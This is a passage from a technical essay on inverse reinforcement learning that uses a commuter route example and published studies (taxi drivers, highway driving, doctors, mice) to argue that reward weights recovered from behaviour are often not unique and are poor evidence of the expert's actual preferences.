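Many distributions over behaviour match the expert's feature expectations, and Ziebart and colleagues objected that Abbeel and Ng's mixtures leave open which one a learner should use. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The same calculation also produces the weights.

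Let pᵢ be the probability of route i and fᵢ its two scores. The problem is to maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, subject to the average scores Σ pᵢfᵢ equalling μ_E and the probabilities adding up to 1.

1. Attach a multiplier to each condition, w for the matching and λ for the total, and add them to the objective: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + w·(Σ pᵢfᵢ − μ_E) + λ(Σ pᵢ − 1).
2. Set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero: −log pᵢ − 1 + w·fᵢ + λ = 0.
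3. Solve for pᵢ, which gives pᵢ = exp(w·fᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(w·fⱼ) over all the routes.

The multipliers on the matching conditions appear where reward weights would. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a route exponentially more likely. The size of a multiplier also measures how strongly its condition restricts the distribution. If the expert's average time score rose slightly, the highest achievable entropy would change by −w₁ times the increase, where w₁ is the multiplier on the time condition.

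Fitting these weights means maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. The gradient is μ_E minus the model's current feature expectations, the same kind of difference that the projection method uses as its weight vector. Plain gradient ascent adds a small multiple of this difference to w in each round. At a match the difference is zero, but w keeps its accumulated value, so the final vector still has a direction.

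A perfectly consistent expert still leaves the weights undetermined. Suppose only A, B and C are available and the commuter always takes B. The model gives every route a positive probability for any finite w, so it can approach this behaviour but never reach it. The probability of B is 79% with w = (5, 5), 96% with (10, 10) and 99.9% with (20, 20). It also approaches 100% for increasingly large multiples of (6, 4), or of any other vector strictly inside the feasible cone. No finite weights maximise the likelihood, which approaches the same limit in every one of those directions.

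Now suppose the commuter takes A on 20% of days, B on 70% and C on 10%. The logarithms of the ratios of these shares have to equal the differences in reward:

- B against A: −0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂ = log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25
- B against C: 0.7w₁ − 0.3w₂ = log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.95

The only solution is w ≈ (4.34, 3.65), so a unit of time is worth about 1.19 units of comfort. Maximum margin planning would give the same vector if the analyst set the losses on A and C to 1.25 and 1.95. The analyst chooses the margins in that method, but here they come from the commuter's departures from B.

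### What do the departures from B mean?

This seems to supply the missing evidence, because the weights are the commuter's own if the commuter's choices follow the exponential formula. For example, a commuter with weights of (6, 4) would take A on 25.9% of days, B on 70.5% and C on 3.5%, and applying the two equations to those shares would return (6, 4).

The answer depends on whether that condition holds. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ − w₂ = log(0.2/0.1), so which weight is larger depends only on whether the commuter takes A more often than C. Suppose that every Monday the commuter takes A because a colleague in the car is in a hurry, and every other Friday takes C because a different colleague gets carsick. If the commuter takes B on all other days of a five-day week, the shares are 20% for A, 70% for B and 10% for C. The weights (4.34, 3.65) would then reflect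 how often each colleague comes along, and the commuter's own trade-off could still be anywhere in the range that the choice of B allows.

Two assumptions about noise can also lead to different rewards from the same data. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a road network with three paths between two points, where one path separates at the first junction and the other two separate from each other later. If the paths are equally good, their model gives each a third of the traffic. An older model, which applies the exponential formula to the best path available after each turn, gives the early branch half and the other two a quarter each. Suppose drivers use all three equally. Under Ziebart and colleagues' model, the paths are then equally good, while under the older one the early branch is worse by log 2, or about 0.69.

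Sometimes the data cannot distinguish the explanations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) compares two accounts of random choice. Economists assume that the decision-maker always picks the best option, but that each option's value includes a random shock the observer can't see. The account used in machine learning assumes that the decision-maker values randomness for its own sake. With suitably matched settings, the two accounts give identical choice probabilities. The commuter who strays to A might therefore have had a good reason that morning, or might have chosen A at random.

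In both accounts, the length of w affects the predicted behavior, which it would not do for a perfect expert. Doubling both weights to (8.69, 7.30) would raise B's share from 70% to 91%, because the rewards would be larger relative to the noise. The method removes the ambiguity of scale by fixing the amount of noise. An analyst who assumed twice as much noise would get weights twice as large, in the same ratio.

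### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the models on 20% of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. They described each path with 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by kind.

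| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Lowest cost, weights from turn-by-turn noise | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model predicted best, by a statistically significant margin. Ziebart and colleagues also converted its weights into seconds and charted the penalty for each kind of turn and for a mile on each type of road, which encourages readers to see the weights as the drivers' trade-offs.

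The predictions are weak evidence for that reading. A model that always picks the fastest route, with no learned preferences, matches 72% of the distance, and the 22 learned weights together add about 6 percentage points. Weights fitted under the older model of noise come within about one point of the best result. The weights were also fitted to 25 drivers at once, and an average of their preferences may not match any one driver's. Nobody compared the weights with what the drivers would say or do if they had to choose between making a turn and driving a minute longer.

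Even perfect prediction would leave some of the weights undetermined, because the features are redundant, like the lane indicators in the highway example. Each segment has one road type and one speed class, so adding 10 seconds per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting the same amount from the cost of every speed class leaves the cost of every path unchanged. The total cost of a motorway mile at a given speed may be well determined, but the part due to the road being a motorway is not. How the total is divided between road type and speed class depends on the optimiser, which tends to keep weights small.

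### What noisy choices can identify

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the general version of the taxi problem. For an expert who chooses with this kind of noise and a reward that is linear in known features, two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a particular set of directions. This set doesn't depend on the weights, and an analyst can compute it from the features and the decision process. In a single decision like the commuter's, a direction belongs to the set if moving along it changes the reward of every available route by the same amount. The shift from road types to speed classes is an example, since it leaves the reward of every route unchanged.

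The commuter's three routes have no such direction, so the shares determine both weights, but they could not determine a third. Suppose B has a sea view that the analyst hasn't measured, and the view is worth 1 on the scale of w. The weights that produce the 20%, 70% and 10% shares are then (1.84, 1.15), a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.19. If the view is worth 1.5, the weights are about (0.6, −0.1), which would mean the commuter slightly dislikes comfort. All three explanations fit the shares, so the theorem identifies the weights only relative to a given list of features.

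If rewards need not be linear in features, shaping remains undetermined even when the expert's choices are noisy. Kang traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics and explains that economists usually remedy this by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and the replacement cost is an input.

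For the commuter, setting the reward of A to 0 gives B a reward of 1.25 and C a reward of −0.69. Setting C to 0 instead gives A a reward of 0.69 and B a reward of 1.95. The differences between routes are the same either way, and the shares determine only those differences. Kang calls this remedy a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is fair as long as nobody reads the individual rewards as preferences.

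The 2026 paper also shows that with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, if errors count according to how much they change behaviour. That condition matters for trade-offs. For the commuter's shares, the standard error of w₁ − w₂ is about √(15/n). With 100 trips, the standard error is 0.39 and the estimated difference is 0.69, which is not quite enough to show at the usual 95% level that time matters more. With ten trips, two on A and one on C, moving one trip from A to C would swap the two weights.

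The method infers an expert's preferences from mistakes, and good experts make few. A more consistent commuter's preferences are therefore harder to estimate. If A and C each get 1% of trips, the standard error for 100 trips rises to about 1.4.

Even if no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour, the estimates still converge at the 1/n rate, to the weights that come closest. For the commuter with two colleagues, more data would bring the estimate ever closer to (4.34, 3.65). Narrow error bars are therefore not evidence that the noise model is right.

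### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains "too little information" for a single answer. Their method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the analyst believes beforehand, and updates it with the expert's actions. The likelihood of taking action a in state s is proportional to

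exp(α Q\*(s, a)),

where Q\* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses how confident the analyst is that the expert picks good actions. The result, the posterior, is a distribution over rewards.

The posterior is unique once the analyst has chosen the prior and α. The analyst must also choose how to summarise it as a single reward. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, while many researchers use the most probable reward.

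This method is the most transparent of them, since it makes its assumptions explicit and reports uncertainty. But the assumptions still affect the answer where the data can't settle it. Suppose the analyst is certain that the commuter on B never errs. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the feasible range. A flat prior over w₁, with weights that add up to 1, has a mean of 0.5, which makes time and comfort equally important. A flat prior over how many units of comfort the commuter would give up for a unit of time has a mean of 1.38. A flat prior over how many units of time the commuter would give up for a unit of comfort also has a mean of 1.38, which makes a unit of time worth only 0.72 units of comfort. All three priors look neutral, but they give different answers, and observing more trips on B would not make them agree.

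If the analyst allows for errors, further trips do change the posterior, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose the routes are A, B and C, the weights add up to 1, and α is 10. A commuter with weights of (0.5, 0.5) would take B 79% of the time, and one with (0.6, 0.4) only 71%, because A would then be nearly as good. A run of trips on B therefore favours equal weights over (0.6, 0.4), by a factor of about 9 after 20 trips and more than 50,000 after 100. If the commuter actually has weights of (0.6, 0.4) and never makes mistakes, the analyst becomes almost certain of the wrong weights, entirely because setting α to 10 assumes mistakes that the commuter doesn't make.

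Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the result also depends on how the posterior is summarised. In a chain of five states, they centred the prior on the true rewards and gave the learner the optimal action for every state. Even then, the most probable reward explained those actions but the posterior mean did not, because it averages over many rewards that don't explain them. In simulated grids, they also found that the estimates came much closer to the true weights when the prior matched the distribution from which those weights were drawn.

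That last result is encouraging for analysts who know something about the expert in advance. For the rest, Choi and Kim's main theorem is more relevant. It shows that most of the earlier rules amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior and some measure of fit, so analysts who use these rules are assuming a prior even if they haven't thought about one. Maximum margin planning, without its loss, has a Gaussian prior, which favours small rewards. Maximum entropy and Syed and Schapire's game both have flat priors but measure fit differently.

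### How far does a principle justify the weights?

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that its choice is less arbitrary than the others because it adds no preference between routes beyond what the matching requires. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) calls maximum entropy "a principled way to identify unique reward parameters" and describes the resulting reward as the least committal one consistent with the demonstrations.

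This is a good argument for prediction, because a learner that has to guess tomorrow's route from average scores alone has no grounds for adding further preferences. It is weaker as an argument about the weights, which are a by-product of assuming as little as possible about which route the commuter will take. If the commuter has strong, definite priorities, there is no reason to expect their own weights to match these.

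The principle also depends on a reference distribution. Snoswell and colleagues rederive the method as finding, among the distributions that match the expert's average scores, the one closest to a reference distribution. Ziebart and colleagues' version uses only the randomness of the environment as the reference, while the related method of relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning adds a baseline policy. Under Ziebart and colleagues' reference, the commuter's three routes are equally likely before any data arrive.

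The weights this rule selects depend on how the map divides the routes. Suppose a more detailed map splits A into two routes that differ only by one side street, and the commuter takes each on 10% of days. Nothing about the commuter or the routes' scores has changed, but B is now seven times as common as each version of A, instead of 3.5 times as common as A. The equations give w ≈ (4.86, 4.86), so the preference for time disappears. A baseline policy that takes A twice as often as B or C would have the same effect on the original map. An analyst who wants to report that a unit of time is worth 1.19 units of comfort therefore has to justify counting A as one route, and the commuter's behaviour can't provide that justification.

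## What happens when researchers read matched weights as preferences?

Abbeel and Ng were well placed to judge whether their weights made sense, because one of them had driven the car in their simulator. The car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any lane or off the road on either side, and leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

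The demonstrator drove for two minutes in each of five styles. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions above all, then preferring the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off the road, in that order. "Nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" meant keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid hitting cars in it. "Right lane nasty" meant driving off the road on the right and coming back to hit cars in the right lane. "Middle lane" meant staying in the middle lane and ignoring the other cars.

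Five of the 15 features record the car's position, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero counts as a collision. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm for 30 rounds, picked a policy by inspection and published six of the weights that generated it. All five learned policies resembled the demonstrated driving. Abbeel and Ng repeated that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but added that the values "generally make intuitive sense". As an example, they cited the "nice" style, which has negative weights on collisions and driving off the road, and a larger positive weight on the right lane than on the other lanes.

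| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767† | −0.0439† | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098† | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056† |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056† | −0.0051† | −0.0573† | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001† | −0.0487† | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
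| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108† | −0.2765† | 0.8126 | −0.5099† | −0.0154† |

(A dagger marks a feature whose total in the demonstration was zero to four decimal places.)

### Do the driving weights make sense?

Some of the weights match the intended preferences. The collision weight is positive in both "nasty" styles, and the lane weights in the "nice" style are in the intended order. But the "nice" weights are odd when read as trade-offs. The right lane's weight exceeds the middle lane's by 0.0240, while the middle lane's exceeds the left lane's by only 0.0001, so the first preference would have to be over a hundred times as strong as the second. The weights for off-road left and off-road right differ by 0.0404, which is more than the difference between the right lane and off-road right, although the driver's stated preferences didn't distinguish between the two sides of the road.

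The "nasty" driver never left the road, so the demonstration could not have revealed a stronger dislike of one side. Yet off-road left has a weight of −0.1098 and off-road right only −0.0056. The difference comes from the learner, because each weight reflects how far the learner's current mixture falls short of the expert on that feature. If the expert's total is zero, the mixture can only match or exceed it, so the weight cannot be positive. All 13 daggered weights in the table are indeed negative. The two off-road weights mean that the learner's mixture at that point had spent about 20 times as long off the road on the left as on the right.

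The "middle lane" style gives the strangest result. Suppose roadworks closed the middle lane and the driver chose a new position by these lane weights alone. The best remaining option would be off-road left, at −0.0108, followed by off-road right, at −0.0154, and the worst would be the right lane, at −0.5099. Read as preferences, the weights imply that a driver who only wanted to stay in the middle lane would rather drive off the road than in another lane. The likely reason is again that the learner's mixture had spent a lot of time in the right lane and very little off the road.

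Even a plausible weight can be misleading when read separately from the others. In the "right lane nasty" style, the right lane has a slightly higher weight than off-road right, although the driver meant to stay off the road except to hit someone. The policy these weights produce still spends 73% of its time off the road on the right. Abbeel and Ng's unpublished distance weights presumably outweigh the difference of 0.0026 between the two.

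### Turning a penalty into a reward

The off-road penalties have a more basic problem. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the five indicators always add up to one. As with the three lanes in the earlier highway example, adding the same constant to all five weights changes the value of every policy equally. Here are the "nice" weights before and after adding 0.05:

| | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
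|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Plus 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0.0577 | 0.0578 | 0.0818 | 0.0465 |

Both sets of weights rank all policies identically, so they explain the driving equally well. But the second set rewards driving off the road. An analyst who compared the published weights for collisions and for driving off the left side of the road might conclude that a collision is 1.75 times as bad as leaving the road. The same comparison would make no sense with the second set, because one weight is negative and the other positive.

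The published zero point doesn't come from the driver either. The algorithm forces the five position weights to add up to zero, as it did with the three lanes, and the published weights do so to within 0.0001 in all five styles. If the ten distance features also cover every situation without overlapping, the sign of the collision weight is also arbitrary.

Of the three observations in Abbeel and Ng's example, only the one about the right lane holds up, because it compares positions with each other. The negative off-road weights depend on the choice of zero point. The collision weight could not have been positive, because the driver avoided every collision. Abbeel and Ng's remark was modest, and they never used the weights to draw conclusions about the driver, but their table shows how easily a reader who already knows the driver's preferences can read the weights as preferences.

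### Explaining doctors' decisions

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, used the projection method to describe how doctors trade off the effects of a treatment. The method's guarantee does not cover this use. Their features are predicted outcomes, such as tumour size and the severity of side effects after each possible treatment, given the patient's history. A larger weight on tumour size than on side effects would then indicate a doctor who treats aggressively.

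Researchers cannot test a different policy on a hospital's past patients, so Bica and colleagues trained a model to predict what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. They used its predictions to estimate the feature expectations of each candidate policy. The process produced a series of weight vectors, and they reported the one whose policy had feature expectations closest to the doctor's.

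Bica and colleagues first tested their method on simulated doctors whose weights they knew. At each step, a simulated doctor decided whether to give a treatment that shrank the tumour but worsened the side effects. In the main test, the true weights were −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects, and the learner had 10,000 patient histories. The researchers trained each method ten times, and theirs came closest to the true weights. A version that did not use patients' histories failed, while one with a simpler prediction model found the right trade-off, but its weights varied much more from run to run.

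This is better evidence than Abbeel and Ng's table, because someone could have found the weights to be wrong. It supports the claim that the projection method can recover weights when the expert maximises a linear reward in the analyst's features. The result is consistent with the weights not being unique. With two features, the cones of feasible weights at all the corners together fill 360 degrees, however many corners there are. A doctor who can treat or not treat at every step, for patients with different histories, has far more alternatives than the commuter's five routes, so the cones are narrower on average and a good match probably leaves less room for the weights to be wrong.

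However, Bica and colleagues report recovered weights for only one of the six settings they simulated. A method that tended to return weights near −0.3 and −0.7 for every doctor would also have passed this test. Recovering −0.7 and −0.3 from a more aggressive doctor would have ruled that out. They simulated such a doctor but report only how well the learner matched the doctor's behaviour. The match was also better in the setting for which they report weights than in most of the others. The learner's total reward in that setting was 0.17 below the doctor's (−2.89 against −2.72), compared with 0.60 below in the setting with equal weights and the same discount factor.

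### Why agreement with guidelines is weak confirmation

Bica and colleagues then applied the method to the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count. The learned policy agreed with the doctors' decisions 83.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative method. Nobody knows these doctors' true weights, so they compared the ranking with medical guidelines and found it consistent with them. In the guidelines, fever and a raised white cell count are signs of a possible serious infection.

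The agreement is some reassurance that the method picked out relevant variables, but it is little evidence of how doctors trade them off. The reverse ranking, with the white cell count first, or almost any other ratio between the two weights would have fitted the guidelines equally well. Doctors who follow the guidelines prescribe antibiotics when these measurements are abnormal, so weights that reproduce their prescriptions are likely to emphasise the same measurements, whatever the doctors' priorities are.

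The ranking also depends on the units, because a weight multiplies a measurement. In the commuter's run from A, the last non-zero weights were equal. If the analyst had scored comfort out of 2 instead of 1, doubling every score, the same run would have ended with weights of (0.32, 0.16), and time would seem to matter twice as much as comfort, even though the commuter and the routes were the same. Temperature and white cell count have no common unit, so the analyst's choice of scale affects which of them ranks higher.

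A doctor may prescribe antibiotics because a high temperature is evidence of an infection, without caring much about the temperature itself. A reward built from predicted temperatures can represent this only as a preference for lowering the temperature. If the learner could also prescribe paracetamol, which reduces fever without treating the infection, these weights would make it an attractive substitute for antibiotics, and the doctor would disagree. As long as antibiotics are the only treatment under study, researchers cannot tell from the records whether the doctor was treating the infection or the fever.

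Bica and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They do not assume that doctors have a linear reward or calculate these predictions, and they claim only to describe how doctors are "effectively behaving". They argue that this description is still useful for auditing doctors' policies and finding differences in practice. That is a fair answer to the objection that doctors don't think in weights, but it doesn't help with non-uniqueness, since a commuter who takes B effectively behaves as if time mattered more and also as if comfort mattered more. Non-uniqueness also makes comparisons between hospitals risky. Three runs of the projection method gave ratios of 2 : 1, 1 : 2 and 1 : 1 for the same commuter, so two hospitals with different weights may not differ in practice.

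A year later, three of the four researchers were more cautious in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021). They write that most earlier work infers a utility function mainly as a mathematical step towards imitating behaviour, not to understand the person. It is difficult, they write, to tell from a utility function alone how aggressive a clinician seems, which the tumour weights were supposed to show, let alone to compare clinicians. They propose also modelling other aspects of decision-making, such as biased beliefs and limited knowledge.

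### Scoring the weights and the behaviour separately

To test whether good imitation implies good weights, researchers need experts whose rewards are known, and they need to score the imitation and the weights separately. Arora and Doshi's survey describes four scores. One is the distance between the true and learned rewards. The other three evaluate the learned policy by its difference from the expert's policy, the share of the expert's demonstrated actions it reproduces, and the value it loses under the true reward, called the "inverse learning error".

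These scores can disagree. Suppose the commuter's true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and three analysts each propose different ones:

| Proposed weights | Distance from true weights | Best route | Inverse learning error | Actions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.28 | B | 0 | 100% |
| (0.72, 0.28) | 0.17 | A | 0.1 | 0% |
| (6, 4) | 6.49 | B | 0 | 100% |

The weights in the first row reverse the commuter's priorities but still get a perfect score for behaviour. Those in the second row are closer to the true weights and correctly favour time, but they lead to the wrong route. The weights in the third row have exactly the right trade-off but are by far the furthest from the true weights, because the distance measure counts harmless rescaling as error.

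For reasons like these, Arora and Doshi consider direct comparison of rewards unhelpful and recommend the inverse learning error. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate the expert. But if the learned behaviour is right, a researcher who uses only that measure will never discover that the learned trade-off is wrong. A better test of the trade-off would compare ratios of weights, after removing any changes that the features make redundant.

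Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method by measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards and, separately, the value that the learned policy lost. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew a reward for each state from a normal distribution. Some simulated experts had almost learned the optimal policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method did substantially better than Ng and Russell's on both measures.

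The comparison shows that one method beat another on both reward accuracy and loss of value, but not that a low loss of value guarantees an accurate reward. Another of the researchers' experiments, using simulated adventure games, suggests that there is no such guarantee. When they replaced the neutral prior with one under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, the learned rewards became significantly more accurate. The extra accuracy came from what the researchers knew about the games, not from the player's behaviour.

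Other experiments had known weights but did not use them to score the result. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) tested the max-margin method on a 10 by 10 grid with five features and randomly drawn true weights. The learner was given ten trajectories of 100 steps each. The score was the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits.

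| Features given to the learner | Max-margin error | Error of their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0473 | 0.0051 |
| Blended with each other | 0.0702 | 0 |
| With random noise added | 0.2473 | 0.0163 |

(The max-margin results varied widely between runs, so the first increase may be partly chance. Their own method is the version that uses natural gradients, which adjust the weights according to how much the policy changes.)

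Blending the features loses no information, because the true reward is still a weighted sum of the new ones, but it changes the weights. Suppose the analyst describes the commuter's routes by their comfort and overall score, which is time plus comfort. The reward 0.6 × time + 0.4 × comfort then becomes 0.6 × overall score − 0.2 × comfort. Comfort now has a negative weight, although the commuter likes it as much as before. Even perfectly recovered weights are therefore meaningful only alongside the exact definition of every feature.

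Neu and Szepesvári also argue that the matching guarantee relies on knowing the right scale. The feature expectations of the learner who takes B nine times out of ten and A otherwise are within 0.076 of the commuter's. If the analyst records comfort in units that make every score ten times smaller, the distance falls to 0.031, but a commuter who cares only about comfort still loses 0.07 in the original units. The guarantee fails because it holds only for weight vectors of length at most 1, and this commuter's weight on the recorded score is now 10.

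In a second test, on sailing, the true weights ranged from −1 to −100,000. Neu and Szepesvári report only the share of states in which the learned policy differed from the expert's, not how much of that range the learners recovered.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, compared seven methods, including the projection method, on a 16 by 16 grid and in a highway simulator. They scored each method by the reward its policy earned and, on the grid, also by the probability it gave to the demonstrations. They did not score the accuracy of the weights. In the highway test, they included three features and the negative of each. Adding the same number to both weights in such a pair leaves the reward unchanged, so the individual weights could not have been unique.

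In a smaller example from the same paper, an expert takes a shortest path across a grid and misses some puddles on the way. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may simply have picked one of many shortest paths. Their method still gives puddles a lower weight than dry ground, because a dislike of puddles makes the observed path more probable. That guess could well be right, but a single path is weak evidence that the expert dislikes puddles.

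### Pilots, drivers and mice

In recent studies, researchers mostly use maximum entropy or related methods and often describe the resulting weights as preferences. They support this reading with quite different kinds of evidence.

*Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reads a ratio of weights most literally. It fits maximum entropy weights to flight data and gets 1.12 for lateral stability, 1.12 for speed stability and 0.69 for vertical stability. It calls this an "operational hierarchy" in which the first two each carry 1.6 times the weight of the third. In support, it reports that removing one feature, which marks a state as nominal, leaves the ranking of all 27 states unchanged. But many ratios can produce the same ranking, so this test does not confirm the ratio. If the other features already determine whether a state is nominal,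 the result is also a sign that the removed feature is redundant, and the analyst could then shift weight between the features without changing any state's reward.

The fit is very good, with the loss falling from 1.335 to a final 0.056. For the commuter, maximum entropy constrained the trade-off least when the fit was nearly perfect, because many weight directions fitted almost equally well. The same may be true of the pilots.

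*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a more careful method. Its subjects drove small vehicles next to a partner, and the researchers fitted the model using the partner's recorded movements instead of predicted ones, so that prediction errors would not distort the drivers' apparent preferences. To check whether the preferences generalise, they refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and scoring the model on that pair's choices. On the full data set, the fitted weights scored −3.346, compared with −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for random guessing, where closer to zero is better. About 70% of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the choice of features and their signs, without fitting any weights.

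The researchers then changed several weights before running the planner. They had fitted the weights only to single moments, so the fit missed problems that build up over time, such as the two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning in place. The drivers had also almost always been moving at cruising speed, so their data didn't show how heavily to penalize standing still. The weights that best described the drivers' choices therefore didn't make the vehicle drive well. The planner's final weights reflect the engineers' corrections as well as the drivers' behavior, so they can't be read simply as the drivers' preferences.

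*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) also works with single moments, but deliberately. It uses linear regression, not feature matching, to find weights that reflect a vehicle's motivations at one instant, aiming to capture brief lapses of judgement. One instant contains even less information about a trade-off than a whole trip does.

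In medicine, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes inverse reinforcement learning as a way to reveal clinicians' implicit preferences from their past actions, such as how they weigh oxygenation against time on a ventilator. It lists three required assumptions: clinicians act optimally or nearly so, their behaviour reflects a coherent reward, and the records cover enough of their decisions. The commuter who always takes B can satisfy all three assumptions, and the weight on time could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

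Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty and cannot ask the expert. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) infer rewards that can change over time. In mice hunting crickets, they identify a small set of objectives that the animals switch between. Their models predicted actions that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and generated longer stretches of behaviour that resembled the mice's own. These results are good evidence that the models capture regularities in what the mice do, but weaker evidence for the particular rewards. Different rewards can predict the same actions, just as all feasible weights predict that the commuter will choose B on the next trip.

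*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) starts with simulations where the rewards are known, including a grid with several tasks, then moves to real mice. It describes the reward it recovers as the internal reward function that the animals use. As with the simulated doctors, success in simulation shows that the method works on agents that fit its assumptions, but it cannot show whether mice fit them.

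*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks inferred rewards against brain data instead of behaviour. It infers the rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena and compares them with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical whose release carries signals related to reward. Average inferred reward and average dopamine level had a correlation of about 0.3. Correlation ignores differences in scale and zero point, so these harmless ambiguities cannot distort the result. But the inferred reward accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine, and a match with total reward would not show how much each feature contributes.

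## What further evidence narrows the weights, and what can be reported without it?

Suppose the commuter's true weights are (0.35, 0.65), but an analyst who ran the projection method from D recovered a 2 : 1 ratio of time to comfort. The error does no harm while B is open, because B is the best route under both sets of weights. Then roadworks close B, and two new routes open.

| Route | Time saved | Comfort | Value under the true weights | Value under the 2 : 1 weights |
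|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.733 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.567 |

A learner that uses the recovered weights takes F. G is better by the commuter's own standard, so the learner loses 0.15 on every trip. Watching the commuter take B for another year wouldn't have prevented this.

Watching one trip after the closure would have narrowed the weights. G is at least as good as F only if comfort matters at least as much as time, so when the commuter takes G, the range of w₁ shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.3–0.5, which excludes the 2 : 1 ratio. How much a choice narrows the range depends on what the commuter turned down. If B had stayed open, the choice of G would also have shown that G is at least as good as B, and the range would have shrunk to 0.3–0.4.

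### Choosing what the expert chooses between

An analyst who controls which routes are open can use this deliberately. B and G tie at w₁ = 0.4, so if the analyst reopens B alongside G, the expert's choice between them halves the range 0.3–0.5. If the analyst can always find such a pair, six choices narrow the original range from a width of 0.4 to less than 0.01.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh extend this halving to the case where each of d states has its own reward. Their two-stage method assumes that the researcher can set every transition probability, that the agent acts optimally each time, and that the researcher sees what it would do in every state.

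1. The researcher pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. One environment can test d/2 pairs at once, so about log₂ d rounds find the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
2. In every other state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The researcher narrows it down by halving, for all states at the same time.

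The number of environments needed is on the order of log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are needed, with ten for the best state, ten for the worst and seven for the gambles.

The reward's scale and zero point remain unknown. The ratio of the commuter's time weight to comfort weight depends on neither, but the ratio of two lane weights depends on the zero point.

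Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study a researcher who has a limited set of environments. At each step, the researcher picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of feasible rewards. This strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible one. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to square y instead of the better square x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If only those two squares have any reward and γ is 0.8, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of x's. If the set had no such maze, y's reward could remain undetermined however many times the researcher used the environments in it.

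### Learning from mistakes

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The person's own reward stays the same, and each task adds a known reward. The person gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy falls more than ε short of optimal. For example, if a learner with the 2 : 1 weights takes F, the commuter shows it G.

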